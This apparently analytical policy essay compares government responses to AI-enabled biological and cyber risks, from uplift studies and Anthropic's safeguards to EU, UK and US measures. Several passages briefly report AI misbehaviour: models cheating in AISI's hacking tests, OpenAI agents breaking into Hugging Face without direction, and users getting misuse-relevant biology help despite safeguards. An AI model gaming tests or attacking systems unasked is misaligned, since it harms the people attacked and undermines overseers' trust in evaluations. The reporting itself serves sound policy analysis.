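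The equivalent biological test would be to ask untrained people to make a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, which nobody could responsibly do. Researchers instead use exam questions, written attack plans, laboratory work with harmless organisms, and simulated laboratories. For example, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an outside evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in simulation. Success in that test would not show that the model could do the same with a pathogen, or that the modified organism would grow in a real laboratory.

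### Studies of attack planning

The best-known early study is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024), from RAND, an American research institute. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist group. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet plus one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person to write a plan. Three more teams with less relevant experience also had access to a model.

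Eight experts rated each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. RAND combined the two ratings by multiplying them and taking the square root, so a plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations got a 3 rather than the ordinary average of 5. This makes sense because an attack needs both the biology and the operations to work.

The plans written with AI were not significantly more viable than those written without it. But only four teams worked without a model, and a study this small could easily miss a real effect. RAND also acknowledged that differences between the teams' members probably mattered much more than access to AI. The press release, quoted by Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, nevertheless concluded that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by non-state groups. The results supported only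 the narrower claim that RAND had found no significant difference with models from the summer of 2023.

Later planning studies gave mixed results. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures.

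Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) set stricter conditions in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They recruited people with a little relevant education and asked them to write plans for scenarios meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some used a model from the start, some worked without one, and some began without one and then revised their plans with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones.

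*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with language models as with the internet alone (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so a more skilled user might have gained more. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse.

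These studies used different models, participants and scoring, so averaging their results would be a mistake. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) reviewed this research in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and concluded that AI so far helps mainly with digital tasks rather than physical ones. Laboratory trials examine the physical tasks directly.

### Trials in a real laboratory

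In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in which eight people carried out basic procedures. It found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. With so few people and such easy tasks, the pilot could show little about whether AI helps.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial that followed in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The participants worked for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received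 goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They tried to produce a harmless virus carrying a fluorescent protein.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew human cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. But the group with AI got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks, and among people who attended nearly every session, its advantage at growing cells was significant. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

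The main result offers limited reassurance because so few people in either group finished. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The result still makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

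Biologists disagree about why AI helped so little. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. A 2026 model recommended the right ones. If bad advice was the main obstacle, newer models may already have removed much of that obstacle, but only another laboratory trial could show that novices would succeed with better advice.

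Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, go further. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* argued that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor defence. A RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey (2025), *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The 2025 trial offers mixed evidence for these arguments. More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow human cells, but about 94 percent of the participants failed to complete the three core tasks.

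This kind of evidence also arrives slowly. The trial ended in August 2025, but its results came out in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Faster studies are less realistic. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial that compared how well the company's new model and Kimi K3 helped novices plan to reconstruct a virus. The trial involved no laboratory work and its result was not statistically significant, but Reflection still used it to assess the risk of releasing the model.

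### Stronger safeguards without an attack

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections. The decision was based on testing, not a biological attack. Anthropic's policy requires these protections if a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if the company cannot yet show that the model is well short of that. Opus 4 did much better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently from any model they had tried. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that the model crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

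The policy therefore requires proof of safety, and uncertainty is enough to trigger a restriction. Anthropic said it concentrated on biology because a virus can spread far beyond its first victims, and because cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made the materials easier to get. The company described the danger as low-probability and high-impact, and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

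The main new safeguard was a set of separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block dangerous material. At first, these models covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop long, detailed assistance rather than single facts that anyone can look up. It also added measures against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data can leave its computers, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the safeguards. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed Opus 4 did not need them.

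This was a reasonable response to evidence that was unlikely ever to be conclusive. The precaution was also fairly easy to adopt, because Anthropic expected a moderate increase in computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests, and could reverse the decision by itself. A legislature that wants to impose similar duties on a whole industry has to persuade more people, and it can't point to an attack as evidence.

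### Findings that researchers withhold

Some of the most alarming evidence about biological misuse may be secret because it is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Anthropic did not publish details of the biological threats it considered most serious, to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document, and some of the redacted material could have helped attackers.

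Security researchers keep secrets too, as Anthropic did with the unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview found. But they can publish the details of a flaw once the software's makers have fixed it and most users have installed the fix. There is no similar fix for a method of making a pathogen more dangerous, so researchers may have to keep it secret indefinitely. The public record on biology is therefore likely to leave out the worst findings permanently.

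Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that it shares its chemical and biological findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. Ministers may therefore know of biological evidence that voters, journalists and most legislators do not. This weakens the observability argument as an explanation of what security agencies believe, but not of public debate.

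### What ten quiet years can prove

Ten years without a large biological attack is weak evidence that a country's yearly risk is tiny. If the risk were 10% every year, the country would still have about a 35% chance of going ten years without an attack.

If every year has the same chance *p* of at least one attack, independent of other years, then the chance of a year without an attack is 1 − *p*, and the chance of ten such years in a row is (1 − *p*)^10.

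| Yearly chance of an attack | Chance of ten quiet years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 26% | 5% |

Statisticians often rule out a value if it would have produced the observed record less than 5 percent of the time. For ten quiet years, setting (1 − *p*)^10 equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), so the record is compatible with a yearly chance as high as about 26 percent. This is an upper bound, and the true chance could be far lower. Other evidence, such as the difficulty of the laboratory work, suggests that it is. But it would take about 300 quiet years to bring the bound below 1 percent.

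The assumption of a constant risk is also generous, because data from the years before capable AI models existed is weak evidence about the risk with them. If only the last two years are relevant, the same calculation gives a bound of 78 percent, which is almost uninformative. The record may also be incomplete. In 1984 members of a religious group in Oregon made 751 people ill by putting salmonella in restaurant salad bars, and the authorities took about a year to establish that it was deliberate.

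Frequent events are much easier to learn from. If investigators count 100 independent break-ins of some kind in a year, the 95 percent range for the underlying yearly rate is about 81 to 122. Undetected break-ins would make the true number higher, but a rise from 100 to 300 would still be obvious within a year. Most of those break-ins would be small, however, and counting them gives little idea of how likely a catastrophic cyberattack is, because that is also a rare event.

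### Does policy follow visible events?

The political scientist John Kingdon found in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a crisis or disaster can draw officials' attention to a problem, but seldom does so alone. It usually has to confirm a worry that people already have. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effect on government agendas depended partly on whether organised groups were ready to use them to press for change. Birkland counted an event as "focusing" if it was sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible greater harm later.

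The announcement of Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face both meet that definition, although neither caused a catastrophe. They also meet Kingdon's condition, because governments had been calling AI hacking a danger since 2023. Cyber agencies and security companies already had remedies to recommend, such as faster patching.

But governments and companies sometimes act before any visible attack. In 2023, the Biden administration set a lower reporting threshold for biology and introduced DNA-screening measures, although nobody was known to have carried out a biological attack with AI. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 is another example. The COVID-19 pandemic may have served as the visible event for biology, and RAND's 2024 study began by citing the pandemic's damage, but governments and companies were still acting on a forecast about AI.

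Cyberattacks moved ahead of biology in AI policy after AI models became much better at hacking, and tests and incidents clearly showed the improvement within months. Visibility alone does not explain the timing, because cyberattacks were common and well recorded long before 2024. Models also improved at biology, but the evidence was a mixture of benchmark scores, conflicting planning studies and a laboratory trial of outdated models. This difference in visibility probably explains much of why officials reacted more strongly to the improvement in hacking.

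That reaction is partly justified, because when officials can measure a danger, they can also measure whether spending money on it works, for instance by tracking how quickly hospitals install patches. But good evidence about hacking only makes estimates of that risk more certain; it doesn't reduce the risk of a biological attack. A government that relaxed its biological safeguards because nothing had happened would be making the mistake in the ten-year example. Some of those safeguards, such as screening orders for dangerous DNA, are useful even while it is unclear how much AI adds to the risk.

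## Britain, the European Union and financial supervisors

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting on defence and foreign policy. The new name and the setting suggest that Britain was already turning its attention to hacking more than a year before Mythos Preview, though the government's explanations of the change only partly support this.

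### What changed at the institute

The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave three examples of the serious risks that the institute would study, in this order: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) used the same order in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. Cyberattacks had not moved up the list since October 2023, when Rishi Sunak also put them after chemical and biological weapons in a speech.

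The institute did narrow its work in one area, as it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech under the new remit. Its founding plan, from November 2023, had included testing for biased outputs and other harms to society, alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control. Kyle told Onwurah that other programmes in his department were dealing with those matters, including one that supports technical and social remedies for discrimination by AI systems.

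The main addition was a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The example of misuse in the press release was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The NCSC's involvement clearly concerned hacking. Kyle said the defence laboratory would help assess "dual-use scientific capabilities", a phrase that fits chemistry and biology at least as well as hacking.

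Kyle also kept loss of control within the remit, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Research on loss of control continued, and the AI Security Institute's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* lists a benchmark for whether AI systems can copy themselves alongside the institute's simulated network attacks. The institute was still publishing biological research in 2026. The 2025 change therefore shifted the focus towards national security and crime, with hacking as one subject among several.

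Kyle gave several reasons. He wrote that the abilities most relevant to national security had risen clearly over the previous 18 months, and that the public expected such an institute to concentrate on them. He also argued that Britain could not enjoy the economic benefits of AI without reducing its risks. He said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping bias from its remit. However, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start.

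Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the tie with defence. She thought it showed that the government was turning to military and intelligence uses of frontier AI, and warned that adversaries could extract sensitive training data from such models. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to the models being approved for use too early, and wanted evaluators to be separate from industry partnerships.

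The same press release gave Khlaaf some grounds for concern, because it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and quoted the company's chief executive. However, a separate government unit had arranged that deal, and AISI has since published findings that are awkward for developers, such as models cheating in its hacking tests. But testing how well a model attacks a network does not show whether armed forces can safely rely on it, which was Khlaaf's question.

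### British cyber agencies and ministers

On May 7, 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a forecast based partly on classified intelligence. It predicted that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find vulnerabilities and write exploits. Attackers were already exploiting newly published flaws within days, and AI would almost certainly shorten that time. The NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, and expected a divide between organisations that kept pace and a large number that did not.

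The analysts were less successful in predicting automation. They judged fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027 and wrote that skilled hackers would have to stay involved. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them. One such event does not prove the forecast wrong, and in the known cases involving spies and criminals, people still chose the targets. The assessment also warned readers to expect technical surprises. Still, an organisation that delayed its preparations until 2027 because of the forecast would have planned badly.

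On April 15, 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the technology secretary and the security minister published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They told them that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had tested before, and that AI hacking ability was doubling every four months instead of every eight. That rate implies eightfold growth in a year, compared with about sixfold under AISI's slightly slower February estimate.

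The warning changed slightly as officials passed it on. A week later, Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services that the model was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than its predecessors, but also described a clear escalation and asked them to keep investing in defence. Operators who received this letter and the earlier one would have had trouble telling how much more capable the model was.

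Kendall and Jarvis asked businesses to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain Cyber Essentials (a government-backed certificate for basic protections), and join a free NCSC service that warns organisations of possible attacks. They said these were the same measures that protect against ordinary hackers. The advice was sensible for most companies, since the AI-driven attacks that the NCSC reported in November relied on known weaknesses. The measures are less useful against a zero-day, although backups and a rehearsed response limit the damage.

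Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, published his own warning in the *Financial Times* at the same time, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). But The Record also quoted him as saying that the ability of frontier models to find vulnerabilities "can ultimately be a good thing for our cyber security". The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced joint advice with the NCSC, which described three uses for defenders: strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating intrusions, and automating the response. The NCSC and the technology department have since planned to use frontier AI to find and respond to cyber risks across the country, as Futurescot reported.

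Legislation moved more slowly than advice, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still going through Parliament when Kendall and Jarvis wrote their letter. The Bill was meant to strengthen the protection of critical services such as hospitals and energy supply. The government had introduced it before Mythos Preview existed, and it places duties on organisations that provide or support such services, not on the developers of AI models. The ministers also promised a National Cyber Action Plan. Britain's response to AI hacking thus consisted mostly of testing models and urging potential victims to protect themselves.

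### Cyber offence in the EU's rules for AI models

The European Union, by contrast, regulates developers by law. The AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's order. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the Union, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

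The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, issued in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signatories must assess four risks in every such model: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, by making them easier to carry out or more damaging. Unlike Biden's order, this definition covers help for less skilled hackers. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

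Under the code, hacking and biological weapons trigger the same duties, and the EU never adopted an equivalent of the lower American computing threshold for biological models. Europe's legal duties therefore treated the two risks equally nine months before Mythos Preview. The act was less helpful when European officials wanted to examine that model, because it reaches foreign developers mainly through models and systems that they offer in the Union or whose output people use there. Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

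### Did the EU get access to Mythos Preview?

According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the first partners were mainly American companies and agencies, including several banks, but Anthropic also let AISI test the model. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank (ECB) and several member states also demanded access. The Next Web (2026) reported that they had learned that the model had found flaws in systems European banks and governments used, but that no EU institution could see the findings.

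Exclusion did less harm where widely used software was concerned, because once a developer fixes a flaw, European banks can install the patch as easily as American ones. But most large banks also run programs that nobody outside the bank can read, and European banks without access could not use the model to search these for flaws. In May Reuters reported that large American banks with access were hurrying to fix scores of weaknesses in their systems, according to Aaj TV's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, told euro-area banks that lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction" and made it more urgent that they act.

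OpenAI took advantage of the dispute by offering its new model to the European Commission, the EU's executive. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Anthropic had just declined to meet members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers under the AI Act began in August 2026.

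Anthropic made a concession before then. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, the company's programme for selected defenders. The Next Web treated this as the end of the standoff, but Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026) reported that the Commission would confirm only "productive meetings" about possible future access. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explained that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would use the model securely. One unsettled question, according to heise online, was how much Anthropic could see of EU systems while European bodies used its model.

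The EU had therefore obtained an offer of access for one agency but none for its banks. The banks still had no access in early July, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). The European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, issued a warning that called for the Union and its member states to have timely access to new frontier models. It opposed limiting access to certain kinds of institution or certain countries, because this would give some banks an advantage over others and fragment the single market. In announcing the warning, the Board also asked the EU to build up its own expertise and "strategic autonomy", a recognition that a foreign company can withdraw the access it grants.

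### Why bank supervisors reacted quickly

Financial regulators were among the first officials to act on Mythos Preview. The World Economic Forum's *Anthropic’s Mythos moment* mentioned reports that American officials were urging large financial institutions to test it and similar systems. Anthropic also agreed to brief an international group of regulators, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos AI model triggers global cyber risk review*.

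Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, explained in July why finance was so exposed to cyberattacks. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) describes banks and payment systems as among the most heavily attacked and most tightly connected parts of the economy. They also rely on long chains of software from many suppliers, so a flaw in one shared program could disrupt many banks at once.

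The economists thought that AI might favour attackers even if both sides adopted it at the same pace, because a defender has to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. This argument is a little too simple, since an attacker who gets in must usually take many more steps undetected, and a bank may need to detect only one of them. The argument is stronger for flaws that let an attacker do damage straight away.

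The BIS also estimated that each attempt at a full attack, using about 100 million tokens, would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other frontier models, and $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. At Mythos Preview's initial success rate of 3 in 10 on AISI's undefended company network, a successful attack would have cost roughly $17,000 to $33,000 on average. The lowest figures are the least informative because the cheapest models may not be able to complete an attack. The estimates are also uncertain. AISI had put the cost of a full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85, less than a tenth of the BIS figure for the newer Opus 4.8.

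The bulletin's figures show a clearer change in newly published flaws. The number rated critical rose from about seven a day in 2018–21 to ten a day in 2022–25, and to almost 20 a day between April 1 and May 18, 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues cautioned that the count also depends on how much software exists and how many people are searching it for flaws. People often report flaws so that others can fix them, so the rise means more work for defenders but not necessarily more attacks.

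Banks may do too little searching for software flaws if left to themselves. If twenty banks use the same payment program and one pays to search it for flaws, that bank bears the whole cost and the other nineteen get the fix for free. The BIS economists saw this as a reason for authorities to coordinate the search and the sharing of results.

The European Systemic Risk Board warned on June 25 that patching faster carries its own risk. Banks normally test a patch before installing it, because a faulty one can stop payments. If too many critical patches arrive together, a bank has to choose between leaving flaws unpatched and installing fixes it has not properly tested. The board expected AI to help defenders too, but only gradually over the next few years, and thought attackers would gain more in the meantime.

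Supervisors could also move fast because they already had the legal powers they needed. In mid-May the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury jointly told British financial firms to fix vulnerabilities faster, watch their suppliers and prepare to recover from attacks. Their joint statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations". They also asserted that current models exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and worked faster and at lower cost, though AISI had not concluded this about attacks on well-defended networks.

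On May 21, 2026, the New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates many of the banks and insurers operating in the state, sent out two letters on cybersecurity risks (Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues, *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks*, 2026). One, for the chief information security officers of companies subject to the department's cybersecurity regulation, warned that frontier models "amplify the potency, scale, and speed" of finding flaws and exploits. It advised companies to update their risk assessments and consider replacing outdated systems before such models became more widely available (Orrick, *NYDFS issues dual advisories on ‘frontier AI’ cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026) noted that this letter was narrower than the department's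 October 2024 guidance on AI and cybersecurity, and dealt with models that speed up the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

The ECB went further. On July 7, Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, gave the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks until October 31 to submit a plan specifying staff, money and dates. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), based the demand on the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an existing EU law on the security of financial firms' computer systems. She wrote that AI had made existing risks faster and larger rather than creating entirely new ones. To free up staff for the work, she postponed a yearly questionnaire on computer risks from September to February 2027. Because the ECB gave up some of its own information to make room for this work, the letter is better evidence of official concern than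 a warning that requires no such sacrifice.

After the summer's break-ins by AI agents during testing, Andrew Bailey wrote to finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 countries. Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks. He called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. Official documents on AI usually avoid such explicit rankings. But Bailey was comparing threats to banks and markets, and his board has no reason to assess whether AI helps anyone make a pathogen, so his ranking is weak evidence of how the risks from hacking and biology compare.

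Bailey asked firms to prepare for many firms to fail at once, and to be able to rebuild their systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing left on them. Britain's National Risk Register describes such a case, in which hackers overwrite financial institutions' data and recovery takes years. Nothing close to that had happened when Bailey wrote. Microsoft and other companies were issuing more patches, but The Record noted that nobody had yet seen attackers widely exploit the newly disclosed flaws.

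## The US executive branch, from deregulation to cyber review of models

President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Less than seventeen months later, he signed an order directing the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, to assess how well AI models can hack. Ten days after that, his administration forced Anthropic to take its two most capable models off the market.

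### Deregulation with exceptions

The rescission ended companies' duty to report large training runs, which had applied at a much lower threshold to models trained on biological data. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would also drop a Biden-era rule on AI exports because the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) found that Trump had consistently resisted proposals that might slow AI development.

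Trump kept the government's AI testers, however. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, but he told the centre to evaluate models for "demonstrable risks", and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" slightly favours a focus on hacking, because hacking ability is easier to test than biological risk.

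The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also addressed both dangers. It directed CAISI to work with AI developers on testing frontier models for cyber risks and for risks from chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. It also called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI-related threats. The plan went further on biology, calling for every institution with federal research money to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. The government was to enforce this rather than rely on suppliers' promises.

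Trump had already addressed biosecurity in a May 2025 order that cut off federal money for dangerous virus research in countries such as China. The order also gave White House officials 90 days to revise or replace the DNA-screening rules that had grown out of Biden's order, but they missed the deadline. So in the summer of 2025, the administration's strictest plans for an AI-related danger concerned biology. Those plans would have placed new duties on laboratories and DNA suppliers, but not on AI developers.

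Trump's next steps gave no sign that he would soon start reviewing models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lists a December 2025 order to protect AI companies from differing state laws. In March 2026 he released a legislative framework for general AI policy and a separate National Cyber Strategy, which called for close coordination with companies and for using America's cyber capabilities in both attack and defence.

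Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. In May, CAISI agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their new models for security risks before release, according to NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI*. By then, the White House was drafting an order on the same subject.

### The order Trump refused to sign

The draft invited companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Participation was voluntary. The day before the planned signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft left for later the obvious question of what the government would do if it found a model dangerous.

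Some of Trump's allies in the industry objected even to this. On May 21, the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. According to Lawfare, he passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk had also spoken with Trump in the hours before the cancellation. One of its sources said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that only "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, had wanted the order. OpenAI, however, reportedly supported the draft (SiliconANGLE,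 2026).

According to The Washington Times (2026), Trump told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. He used the rivalry with China as a reason to leave developers alone, although in 2026 it also gave him a reason to worry about hacking.

Trump signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable changes. The government's preview period shrank from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary joined the officials whom the agencies had to consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to be Vice President JD Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had won little more than a delay, because Trump then signed practically the same document.

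### How the June 2 order works

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, 60 days to set up a review that works as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model".
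2. A company developing a model may ask the government whether it passes that threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.
4. If the model is covered, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The company and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

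For example, a company that planned to give a covered model to a group of banks on October 1 could give the government access from September 1. The order does not specify how long the banks should have the model before the public gets it. It also gives the government no power to stop the release if the September tests go badly, so the signed text does not answer the question Mitchell raised about the draft.

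The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The White House also posted on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026). The law firm A&O Shearman was less sure how voluntary the system would be. Its *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* warned that a developer who stayed out might attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. The accounting firm EY reported similar fears among the order's opponents, who also objected to security agencies defining which models it covered.

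There is good reason to keep the test secret, since published tasks would soon end up in models' training data and might also teach attackers something. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it equally to rival companies. A&O Shearman pointed out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Being chosen has commercial value, because a bank on the list could use the new model to search its own software for flaws before its competitors had access.

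The rest of the order deals with defence and law enforcement. It directs agencies to strengthen their own networks and work with industry to run a clearinghouse for software flaws, and it directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It creates no new crimes and provides no new money, and only requires the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes have funds to spare for AI that detects vulnerabilities.

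### A model the order leaves out

Because the NSA's test measures only hacking, a model could be very dangerous in another way and still not be covered. For example, a company could train a model almost entirely on DNA and protein sequences. The model might be far better than any earlier system at predicting which changes would make a virus spread more easily, but unable to write a working exploit. It would score close to zero on the NSA's test, so the director would have no basis for designating it. The 30-day preview would not apply, and neither would the process for choosing trusted partners, who in this case might have been vaccine makers.

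Under Biden's order, the same company would have had to report Helix if training it took 5 × 10^23 operations, five times the threshold for biological models. It would also have had to hand over the results of any tests of whether the model could help someone acquire or use a biological weapon.

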